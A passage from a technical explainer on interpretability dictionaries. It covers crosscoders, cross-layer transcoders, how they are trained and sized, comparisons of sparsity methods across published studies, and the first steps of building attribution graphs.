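which is what a single MLP with all the neurons of both would produce. The two layers act almost in parallel. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split one step between neighbouring layers at little cost.

Superposition can then extend over both layers, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. For example, a neuron in layer 7 might fire on academic citations and HTTP requests, and a neuron in layer 8 on citations and Korean text. Both write to the direction for citations. A citation produces two contributions, while an HTTP request or a Korean sentence produces only one, so a later layer can identify citations with a threshold between the two. A dictionary given only the layer 7 neuron's output could not distinguish citations from HTTP requests, but one that covers both layers can learn a feature that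 fires only when both neurons do.

It is unclear how common this is in real models. Lindsey and colleagues found features that grow gradually over several layers, as expected if the layers built them together. But they pointed out that a model could also produce a feature at one layer and merely amplify it at the next. Distinguishing the two would require analyzing the circuit.

### Hopping back to the source

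For circuits, the main attraction of a causal crosscoder is a shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues call "hopping back". Suppose feature $j$ reads at layer 1 and writes to every later layer, and feature $i$ reads at layer 10 with encoder direction $e_i$. According to the crosscoder, $j$'s part of the residual stream at layer 10 is $f_j\, d_j^{10}$, so, by the same arithmetic as for transcoders, its contribution to the input of $i$ is

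$$f_j\,\big(d_j^{10} \cdot e_i\big).$$

The analyst can draw one edge from the feature at layer 1 to the feature at layer 10, instead of tracing copies through every layer between them. A circuit made of these edges can have far fewer steps than the model has layers.

The shortcut works only because the crosscoder has learned from correlations which direction at layer 10 goes with activity at layer 1. Suppose feature $j$ detects the word "Paris" and an MLP at layer 5 responds by writing a direction for France. The France direction then appears at layer 10 nearly every time $j$ fires, and training may include it in $d_j^{10}$. The graph would then show "Paris" acting directly on layer 10 and omit the lookup at layer 5. Lindsey and colleagues' warning about the three-node graph applies to every such shortcut.

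### One crosscoder against 18 autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether layers share enough structure to make a shared dictionary worthwhile by training an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. They compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer, using the same sparsity coefficient, and looked for the best dictionary size at each level of training compute.

The result of comparing a crosscoder with per-layer SAEs depends on whether they have the same total number of features or the same training compute. A crosscoder feature takes more compute to train than an SAE feature because it has an encoder and a decoder direction at all 18 layers. Training a crosscoder with 180,000 features takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 180,000 features each. Training 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each, or 180,000 in total, takes one eighteenth of that compute.

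With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the separate SAEs. The summed penalty is no lower when layers share a feature, so it doesn't explain the improvement. Lindsey and colleagues attribute it to one crosscoder feature replacing copies in several SAEs, which frees the rest of the dictionary for other concepts. With the same compute, the SAEs had the lower loss, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to match them.

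Both comparisons measure how well a few features describe each layer. For a circuit, the total number of active features matters more, because each one is a potential node. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also counted active features over the whole model, adding up the counts of the 18 SAEs. The crosscoder had far fewer active features for the same error. However, this count treats a crosscoder feature with 18 directions as one item, which overstates the crosscoder's advantage if the feature doesn't represent the same concept in every layer.

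A crosscoder groups features across layers during training. An analyst could in principle get the same reduction afterward by grouping SAE features that fire on the same tokens, but Lindsey and colleagues expected this to be difficult, partly because SAE training is random and the dictionaries at two layers may divide up the same concepts differently.

### Features that spread and drift

The length of a feature's decoder direction at each layer shows how strong the feature is there. In a random sample of 50 features, most were strongest at one layer and weaker in the layers before and after it. The drop was sometimes sudden but more often gradual, and many features had decoder directions of considerable length at most or all layers.

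Lindsey and colleagues also found that the features' directions changed from layer to layer. Most were much more stable than chance would predict but still drifted a long way, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features kept nearly the same direction for as long as they lasted, while at least one persisted through the whole model even though its direction changed quickly. If the residual stream merely carried features forward, their directions would stay the same, so something in the later layers must be rewriting them.

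In a smaller experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that reads the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, and in both. For features in both, the directions before the MLP and in its output were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was low and varied widely. Based on this result, they suggest that MLPs rewrite many features in new directions.

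The same crosscoder also gave some evidence of how an MLP forms new features. One feature in the MLP's output fires on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features that each fire on one of these words in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw this pattern of specific features feeding a more abstract one, though they reported it only as an impression. They also judged, again informally, that crosscoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features.

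### Cheaper versions

Because many features are strong only near one layer, Lindsey and colleagues tried restricting each feature to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers instead of giving it a direction at all 18. Setting $K = 1$ gives separate SAEs, and $K = 18$ gives the full crosscoder. The loss changed roughly linearly between these extremes. They had hoped to find an intermediate window that captured most of the benefit with a fraction of the compute, but a windowed crosscoder only did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that took the same compute to train.

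The weakly causal version was slightly less compute-efficient than separate SAEs and slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal crosscoder. It needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to perform equally well. Most of the compute goes into the decoder, and code that skips inactive features could greatly reduce it. Lindsey and colleagues thought that such code might even make the weakly causal version more efficient than SAEs.

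They also wrote that both causal versions had helped simplify graphs of interacting features in their unpublished work, but that they didn't yet know how to check such graphs against the model.

### Shared features still need edges

Even a good set of crosscoder features doesn't show how the features at one layer produce those at the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this gap in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The researchers trained an acausal crosscoder on activations from 17 places in the model. For each MLP neuron and each token, they identified the feature that contributed most to the neuron's input.

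On average, this top feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions. When the researchers kept only the top feature at each neuron of the second layer, they retained just 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction had preserved. They then trained crosscoders with an extra penalty on every contribution except the largest, which raised this figure to 63%.

In an ordinary crosscoder, most neurons respond to several features at once, so a researcher can't work out the MLP's output one feature at a time. The dictionary had only 1,536 features, twice the width of the residual stream, and a larger one might give a different result. A crosscoder that reconstructs the residual stream reduces the number of nodes but doesn't by itself simplify the edges, which still have to pass through nonlinear neurons, as they do with SAEs.

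### Do crosscoder features really use many layers?

Lindsey and colleagues judged how widely a feature is spread by the lengths of its decoder directions. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that these lengths are misleading. They compare two measures. Norm coherence uses the decoder lengths and divides their sum by the largest:

$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\|}{\max_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\|}.$$

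It ranges from 1, when a feature has weight at one layer only, to $L$, when its directions are equally long at all $L$ layers. Functional coherence has the same form but measures how much the feature's activation depends on each layer. The researcher sets the crosscoder's input from layer $\ell$ to zero, leaves the other inputs as they are, and records the relative change in the activation. If $S_i^{\ell}$ is the average of this change over many tokens, then

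$$c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}.$$

The following numbers are for an invented feature in a crosscoder that covers eight layers. Its normal activation is 10, and for simplicity there is only one token.

| Layer | Decoder length | Activation with this layer's input set to zero | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.8 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 0.03 |
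| 3 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 0.10 |

The decoder lengths add up to 7.1 and the largest is 1.0, so the norm coherence is 7.1. The relative changes add up to 1.6 and the largest is 0.80, so the functional coherence is 2.0. The feature's decoder spans nearly the whole range of layers, but layers 4 and 5 largely determine whether the feature fires.

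Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder's features had an average norm coherence above 7 out of a possible 8 and an average functional coherence of about 2.

Part of the gap may come from how they trained the crosscoder. They used BatchTopK and did not penalise the lengths of decoder directions, so nothing discouraged a feature from having long directions at every layer. The summed penalty of Lindsey and colleagues discourages unneeded length, and most of their features peaked at one layer. Nobody has reported the functional coherence of that original design.

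Norm coherence describes the layers a feature's decoder writes to, while functional coherence describes the layers its encoder reads from. Neighbouring residual streams contain much of the same information, so an encoder that reads a concept clearly at layer 4 gains little from reading it again at layer 6, even if the concept is still there. A functional coherence of 2 therefore shows that the encoder relies on few layers, but not that the concept exists in only a few.

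### Shared factors and masked layers

Demou and colleagues blame two properties of the standard crosscoder. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, with nothing connecting them to those of other layers, and the loss doesn't discourage a feature from relying on a single layer. Their factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder) changes both.

The first change replaces the separate matrices with shared factors. Let $E_{j,i,\ell}$ be the encoder weight from coordinate $j$ of the residual stream at layer $\ell$ to feature $i$. In the simpler of their two versions,

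$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{\ell r}.$$

Each of the $R$ components combines a direction in the residual stream (the numbers $W_{jr}$) with a pattern of strength over the layers (the numbers $V_{\ell r}$). All features share these components, and feature $i$ differs from the others only in how much of each it uses (the numbers $U_{ir}$). Adjusting one of these amounts during training can change the feature's weights at every layer at once. The decoder has factors of the same kind. Most of the main results come from a more flexible version, in which the pattern over layers can also depend on the feature. Demou and colleagues chose the number of components to give the fmxcoder about as many weights as the standard crosscoder, so extra capacity can't explain its better results.

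The second change is to hide layers at random during training. For each token, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being replaced by zeros, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. When layer 4 is hidden, a feature that reads only that layer fails, but one that reads several layers can still fire.

Demou and colleagues measured reconstruction error and tested how well single features match known categories. For each of six tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the profession in a biography, they picked the one feature that best separated the classes and calculated its F1 score on new examples. The table gives the average over the six tasks. Reconstruction errors are comparable only within a row.

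| Model | Measure | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared factors | Shared factors and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Error | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | F1 (%) | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | F1 (%) | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Error | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| | F1 (%) | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
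| Gemma 2 2B | Error | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| | F1 (%) | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder had a higher error than the SAEs on all four models. This doesn't contradict the 18-layer experiment. Here the crosscoder has 16,384 features, 64 of them active, for all eight layers, while each SAE has that many for a single layer. The two methods then take similar compute to train, and Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder also did worse than SAEs when training compute was similar. The standard crosscoder's low F1 scores on three of the models are more worrying, because they suggest that sharing features across layers can damage the features themselves.

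Shared factors removed most of the damage. The error fell to the SAEs' level or below on three models, but on Gemma 2 2B, the largest, it was still about 30% higher. The F1 scores rose above those of the SAEs on every model.

In Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed at about 2 with shared factors alone and roughly doubled only when Demou and colleagues added masking. But masking also lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points and slightly increased the error. The features that did best on the six tasks, those trained with shared factors but no masking, therefore depended on about as few layers as the standard crosscoder's features. This weakens the claim that crosscoder features are poor because they depend on few layers, since shared factors produced the larger gains without changing that dependence.

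Demou and colleagues' best evidence for the claim comes from reading the features. In a masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while one for digits had 1.0. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge from each feature's top tokens whether it represented a meaningful concept or a surface pattern such as punctuation. On Gemma 2 2B, the number of meaningful features rose from 405 in the standard crosscoder to 3,319 in the masked fmxcoder, and it at least tripled on the other models. This comparison didn't include an fmxcoder without masking, so it can't separate the effect of masking from that of the shared factors. They also caution that a cheap judge like GPT-4o-mini can't always reliably tell meaning from grammar.

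The main results come from one training run per model and variant, with a single dictionary size. They cover only eight middle layers, so the method's behaviour over the full depth of a model is unknown. The best amount of masking seems to vary with the model and the data.

Demou and colleagues tested features but did not build circuits. They didn't measure how one feature affects another or check whether a graph of fmxcoder features would be smaller or more accurate. Their central measure, functional coherence, is also of little use for the causal crosscoders that researchers prefer for circuits, because a causal feature that reads from one layer has a functional coherence of exactly 1 by design. Hopping back depends on this property, which gives the feature a definite place in the model.

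## Cross-layer transcoders and how they are trained

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is the strictly causal crosscoder that researchers use most for circuits. It predicts the MLPs' outputs rather than the residual stream, so it also has the simple edges of a transcoder.

### One token through three layers

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at one token position just before the MLP of layer $\ell$, and let $y^{\ell}$ be that MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues give each layer its own encoder and its own features, with activations

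$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\big).$$

JumpReLU zeroes any encoder output below its feature's learned threshold. The prediction for an MLP's output adds up contributions from the features of its own layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{k}.$$

The matrix $W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}$ contains one direction for each feature of layer $k$, used only for predicting the MLP output at layer $\ell$.

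The following numbers are for an invented model with three layers, a two-dimensional residual stream and one feature per layer. All three thresholds are 0.5.

| Feature | Reads at | Encoder output | Activation | Direction for MLP 1 | Direction for MLP 2 | Direction for MLP 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | layer 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |
| B | layer 2 | 0.3 | 0 | none | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
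| C | layer 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | none | none | (1, 1) |

Only feature A can write to the first MLP's output, so the prediction there is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). At layer 2, feature B is below its threshold, so A again supplies the whole prediction, 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 1). At layer 3, A and C together give 2 × (0, 0.2) + 1.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 1.9). Feature A doesn't read the stream at layer 2, but it can still predict the second MLP's output if that MLP usually writes (1, 1) when A fires.

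During training, every encoder reads the original model's residual stream, so a bad prediction at layer 1 doesn't affect what the encoder at layer 3 receives. Errors build up across layers only when researchers run the model with the CLT in place of its MLPs.

### The two parts of the loss

The first part of the loss is the squared error, summed over layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2.$$

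If the true outputs in the example were (2.2, 0.1), (1, 0.8) and (1.5, 2.0), the squared errors would be 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, for a total of 0.10. All three errors affect how training adjusts feature A's encoder, because A writes to all three layers.

The second part penalises active features:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \|d_i^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

Here $\|d_i^{\ell}\|$ is the joint length of all the decoder directions of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Feature A has a joint length of 1.24 and an activation of 2. With $c = 4$, the value used in the training recipe of Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) in *Circuits Updates*, its penalty is tanh(9.9), almost exactly 1. If its activation were 0.1, the penalty would be 0.46. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active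 features, and once a feature is clearly on, shrinking its activation slightly barely lowers the penalty.

It also favors sharing features across layers. A CLT feature adds at most $\lambda$ to the loss on a token, however many layers it writes to, whereas 18 separate features could add up to $18\lambda$. The summed penalty of the original crosscoders did not favor sharing in this way. Hansen, who trained CLTs for small Qwen3 models, tried summing the lengths at each layer instead of using the joint length. This made little difference to how active features were distributed over the layers, and it made $c$ harder to set because decoder lengths varied more. Since tanh levels off at 1 with either measure of length, switching between them probably does little to reduce the advantage of sharing.

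### Training thresholds and reviving dead features

Training adjusts each parameter according to the slope of the loss, but for a JumpReLU threshold this slope is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change in the threshold has no effect unless an encoder output lies exactly at it. Conerly and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope whenever the encoder output falls within a window around the threshold. They use this slope to adjust the encoder weights as well as the thresholds.

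The other common problem is dead features, which never fire. A feature that has stopped firing doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss can't bring it back. Conerly and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for each inactive feature,

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - h_i)\, \|d_i\|,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the threshold and $h_i$ the encoder output. This pushes $h_i$ up towards the threshold. They set $\lambda_P$ to just 3 × 10⁻⁶, because nearly all features are inactive on any given token and the many small pushes add up. They also start $\lambda$ at zero and raise it steadily over the whole run, so that features can become useful before the pressure to switch off grows strong.

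Conerly and colleagues found the extra penalty extremely helpful but hadn't tested most of their choices separately. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025), researchers at five organisations report replications and warn that the penalty can keep features alive without making them contribute anything. Having few dead features is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is good.

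### Why the cost grows with the square of the depth

In an 18-layer model, a feature that reads at layer 1 needs 18 decoder directions, one that reads at layer 2 needs 17, and one that reads at layer 18 needs a single direction. The CLT therefore has

$$18 + 17 + \dots + 1 = \frac{18 \times 19}{2} = 171$$

decoder matrices. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for the same model have 18, and both methods need 18 encoders. A 36-layer model would need 666 decoder matrices for a CLT and 36 for PLTs. With the number of features per layer held constant, doubling the depth nearly quadruples the size of the CLT's decoder. (The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has no MLP in its first layer, so their CLT covers 17 layers and has 153 decoder matrices.)

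A CLT can easily have more parameters than the model it is used to explain. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. With 65,536 features per layer, each encoder or decoder matrix has about 134 million weights. The 16 encoders and 136 decoders together have about 20 billion weights, compared with a little over one billion in the model.

If the total number of features stays constant instead, the cost grows only in proportion to depth, because an average feature writes to about half of the layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of training CLTs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, assuming that the chips reach half their maximum speed:

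| Model | Features in total | Training tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

The larger run takes 18 times as much compute. A factor of 7.5 comes from using 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the greater depth and width of the 9B model.

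Large CLTs don't fit on one chip, so training them also requires sending data between chips. Ameisen and colleagues divide the features among the chips. Each chip calculates its features' share of every layer's prediction, and the chips then exchange these shares to add them up. For the same amount of arithmetic per chip, a CLT sends more data over the network, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model.

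Training also requires the inputs and outputs of every MLP for the same tokens. Storing a billion tokens' worth from a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes, according to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Researchers with less storage can keep a smaller buffer and refill it, but then they can't shuffle the data as thoroughly. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs trained on unshuffled tokens were significantly worse. In the replications, not shuffling made training less stable but had little effect on the final result.

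Several groups have tried to shrink the decoder. Tigges's *Cross-Layer Coding* (2025), an open training library, can give each reading layer one decoder matrix for all the layers it writes to, which reduces the number of decoder matrices for GPT-2 small from 78 to 12. In the replications, a similar design needed learned scaling factors for each target layer to work well. It did no better than the incremental CLT, in which features share the weights that write to a given layer. Incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. They matched full CLTs of equal size only with a skip connection, a linear map from each MLP's input to its predicted output.

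### Anthropic's largest CLTs

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported results for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that was then less than a year old. They trained CLTs of several sizes, starting from 300,000 features. The largest had the following results:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
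| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

L0 counts active features across all layers, so the CLT for the 18-layer model uses about five features per layer on each token. The Haiku CLT has three times as many features and nearly three times as many active ones, yet its normalized error in reconstructing the MLP outputs is almost twice as large.

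Larger CLTs were better on both models. For the 18-layer model, the error fell while L0 stayed about the same. For Haiku, both error and L0 fell, but only because Ameisen and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty as the CLT grew. They also trained larger CLTs for longer, so the improvement can't be credited to size alone.

### Controlling the number of active features

Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because this gave graphs they could interpret. Analysts usually prune the graph afterwards, so the CLT doesn't have to be as sparse as the final circuit. The replications compared different combinations of training sparsity and pruning on GPT-2. They recommend training with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the pruned graph should contain.

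With the tanh penalty, the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and discovers the resulting L0 at the end of training. Hitting a target can therefore take several expensive runs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, penalise the distance from a target $L_0^*$ instead:

$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^*}\,\big(L_0 - L_0^*\big)^2.$$

The pressure weakens as L0 approaches the target, so training can stall before L0 reaches it. TopK avoids this problem by keeping a fixed number of features, but the researcher must decide whether that number applies to each layer or to the whole model.

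### Four CLTs for the same model

In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four ways of controlling sparsity in CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. The researchers, from ByteDance and two universities, trained each CLT on 3.2 billion tokens with 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.2 million in total. The name of one method, Per-Layer TopK, refers only to how it selects features. Those features still write to all later layers, unlike the features of a PLT.

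- **JumpReLU** uses learned thresholds and the penalty above, with a target of 360 active features per token.
- **Per-Layer TopK** keeps the ten highest-scoring features in every layer, 360 in all.
- **Cross-Layer BatchTopK** keeps the highest-scoring features over all layers and all tokens in a training batch, with an average of 360 per token.
- **Cross-Layer TopK** keeps the 360 highest-scoring features on each token, in whatever layers they occur.

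The researchers measured the variance that each CLT left unexplained in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. They then built attribution graphs for 100 prompts and calculated two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features.

| Method | L0 | Unexplained variance | Dead features | Replacement | Completeness |
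|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 3.0% (in training) | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK had the lowest unexplained variance and the highest scores on both graph metrics. It is most directly comparable to Per-Layer TopK, which differs only in how it divides the 360 features among layers. Letting the CLT determine the division lowered unexplained variance by only 0.57 percentage points but raised the replacement score by 0.04.

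The researchers attribute the better graphs to better reconstruction, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In their table, JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which they explain by its larger number of active features. Cross-Layer BatchTopK had the same replacement score as Per-Layer TopK, despite having fewer active features and reconstructing the outputs less well. The layers in which features are active may affect the graphs in a way that average reconstruction doesn't capture.

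JumpReLU missed its target by 92 features and left two fifths of its dictionary unused. The researchers found it sensitive to $\lambda$, because many features die if L0 falls too quickly. They used the penalty with a target rather than the tanh penalty from Anthropic's recipe. The GPT-2 replications did use tanh, and in them JumpReLU gave the best CLTs at the sparsity levels tested, though it needed more tuning than TopK. Its poor result on Qwen3 may therefore be due to the penalty or the tuning.

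During training, Cross-Layer BatchTopK had the lowest unexplained variance, 26.98%. But a researcher who analyses one prompt has no batch to select from, so each feature needs a fixed threshold. The usual method averages the smallest activation that survived selection in each batch, ignoring batches in which the feature never fired. This makes the thresholds too high, especially for rare features, and L0 dropped from 360 to 289. *Cross-Layer Coding* recommends training with BatchTopK but adds a step that rescales the thresholds until each layer's L0 matches its value before conversion. The Qwen3 comparison used the usual method, so it doesn't measure how well BatchTopK performs with this correction.

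### Which layers get the features

Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. With ten features in every layer, Per-Layer TopK left about 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer.

Cross-Layer TopK gave most of layers 10 to 22 between 12 and 14 active features, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16, and gave the last layer only 0.9. Between layers 5 and 27, it generally gave more active features to harder layers, as measured by the unexplained variance under Per-Layer TopK (a correlation of 0.85). JumpReLU also peaked at layer 16 but varied far more, from 1.4 to 28.5 features.

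Cross-Layer TopK reconstructed the first 27 layers better than Per-Layer TopK but the last nine worse. The largest improvement was 2.0 percentage points, at layer 1, and the largest decline was 2.2, at layer 35.

The early layers are easy to reconstruct but still get many features (13.8 at layer 3, for example), because a feature that reads there can help predict nearly every MLP output while counting as only one active feature. This may also lead a CLT to skip steps that the model takes. The last layers need few features of their own, partly because earlier features already predict some of their outputs.

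### Skipping the zeros

On each token, 360 of the 1.2 million features are active, so ordinary matrix multiplication in the decoder would consist almost entirely of multiplying by zero. The ByteDance team used a sparse decoder, which looks up only the directions of active features and adds them. They also split the decoder among chips by output dimension instead of by feature, so the chips exchange short lists of active features rather than full predictions.

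On 128 chips, the time per training step fell from 1.025 seconds to 0.355, making training 2.9 times as fast. Splitting the decoder differently made training 1.9 times as fast even with ordinary multiplication, and looking up only the active features accounted for the rest of the speedup.

Other CLTs can use sparse decoding too. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trains with JumpReLU and switches to a sparse decoder once L0 has fallen far enough. Sparse decoding is simpler with Cross-Layer TopK because the number of active features is known in advance. McDougall and colleagues also used sparse code for their CLTs, which made the arithmetic grow roughly in proportion to depth. The number of weights still grows with the square of the depth, so memory remains a constraint.

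### What a larger dictionary buys

Fixing L0 exactly also makes it possible to vary the size of the dictionary without changing its sparsity. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the researchers trained CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer and, separately, with 5 to 20 active features per layer on average. If $m$ is the number of features per layer and $k$ the average number active, the unexplained variance followed

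$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}.$$

Doubling the dictionary size lowers the unexplained variance by about 11% of its current value, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%. If the trend for dictionary size continued far beyond the tested range, reducing the unexplained variance from 27% to 13.5% would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

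Better reconstruction is also only a proxy for better circuits. In one of the GPT-2 replications, researchers further trained per-layer transcoders with skip connections to make the model's final predictions match the original's. The predictions improved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly and found the results unstable and noisy.

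### Open tools for training

Draye and colleagues released CLT-Forge in March 2026. It covers the whole process, from storing activations to labelling features with a language model and displaying graphs. It can compress stored activations by a factor of up to 3.6 to save disk space, but this introduces a 12.5% error in the activations.

Draye and colleagues trained two example CLTs, each on a single machine with eight H100 chips. The GPT-2 CLT has 24,576 features per layer and took about five hours to train on 209 million tokens. The Llama 3.2 1B CLT has 65,536 features per layer and took about 17.5 hours on 307 million tokens. Both explained about 75% of the variance. The final L0 was 10 for GPT-2 and 22.5 for Llama. These are probably averages per layer, since ten active features across GPT-2's 12 layers would be less than one per layer.

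Another way to save compute is to start from existing dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues built the initial CLT out of trained single-layer transcoders. Simply joining these gave many copies of the same concept, so they went through the layers from first to last. Each time they chose a feature, they excluded the features in later layers whose encoder directions best matched its decoder direction. They then began training with a high L0 target and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

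### Which models have CLTs

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of circuit-tracer, the library that builds attribution graphs, in May 2025. It worked only with PLTs at first, and its developers added support for CLTs later that year. Several groups have since published CLTs that anyone can download:

| Model | Released CLTs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 and 2.5 million features | circuit-tracer |
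| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 features | circuit-tracer |
| GPT-OSS 20B | one CLT, labelled "131k" | circuit-tracer |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | widths of 256k and 512k, L0 of 50 and 150 | Gemma Scope 2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B (base versions) | one for each model, labelled "20k" | bluelightai |
| Qwen3 8B (base version) | 32,768 features per layer | *Cross-Layer TopK* |

The size labels don't all refer to the same quantity. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that the numbers in the names of the Llama CLT and the smaller Gemma 2 CLT give the width of the largest decoder, which takes in features from every layer. The 426,000 features for Gemma 2 2B are a total across its 26 layers, with 16,384 in each, so this CLT is much smaller than one with 426,000 features per layer.

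Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* (2025) lists only PLTs as supported dictionaries for the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, but the list is incomplete. Hansen trained bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* and reports that they work with the library. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained single-layer transcoders for all five model sizes but CLTs only for the two smallest. For the 4B, 12B and 27B models, they offer crosscoders that cover only four layers of the residual stream. A researcher who wants to trace circuits through every MLP of these larger models has to use PLTs or pay to train a CLT.

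## From trained features to an attribution graph

A trained CLT provides features but no circuit. To find a circuit, a researcher picks one prompt and calculates how the features active on it affect one another and the model's next token. The result is an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues worked out the procedure for CLTs, and it needs only a small change for PLTs.

### Replacing the MLPs

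The researcher first replaces every MLP's output with the CLT's prediction. The resulting replacement model keeps the original model's attention blocks. Each encoder now reads a residual stream that contains the CLT's errors from earlier layers, so errors can build up.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two agreed on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't raise the figure.

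Reconstructing each MLP accurately doesn't guarantee that the whole model will behave like the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacement models from the strongest neurons in each MLP, most with learned linear corrections. Transcoders reconstructed the MLPs more accurately than some of these models and less accurately than others, but they distorted the original model's predictions substantially more than any of them.

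### An exact copy for one prompt

A copy that so often disagrees with the model is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction. The researcher therefore builds a local replacement model, which applies to a single prompt. This means running the original model on the prompt, recording the following numbers and holding them constant:

- the attention weights, which determine how much each head copies from each earlier position;
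- the normalisation denominators (before a block reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size);
- the error at each layer and position, which is the MLP's true output minus the CLT's prediction.

In the invented three-layer model of the previous section, the first MLP's output was (2.2, 0.1) and the CLT predicted (2, 0), so the error is (0.2, 0.1).

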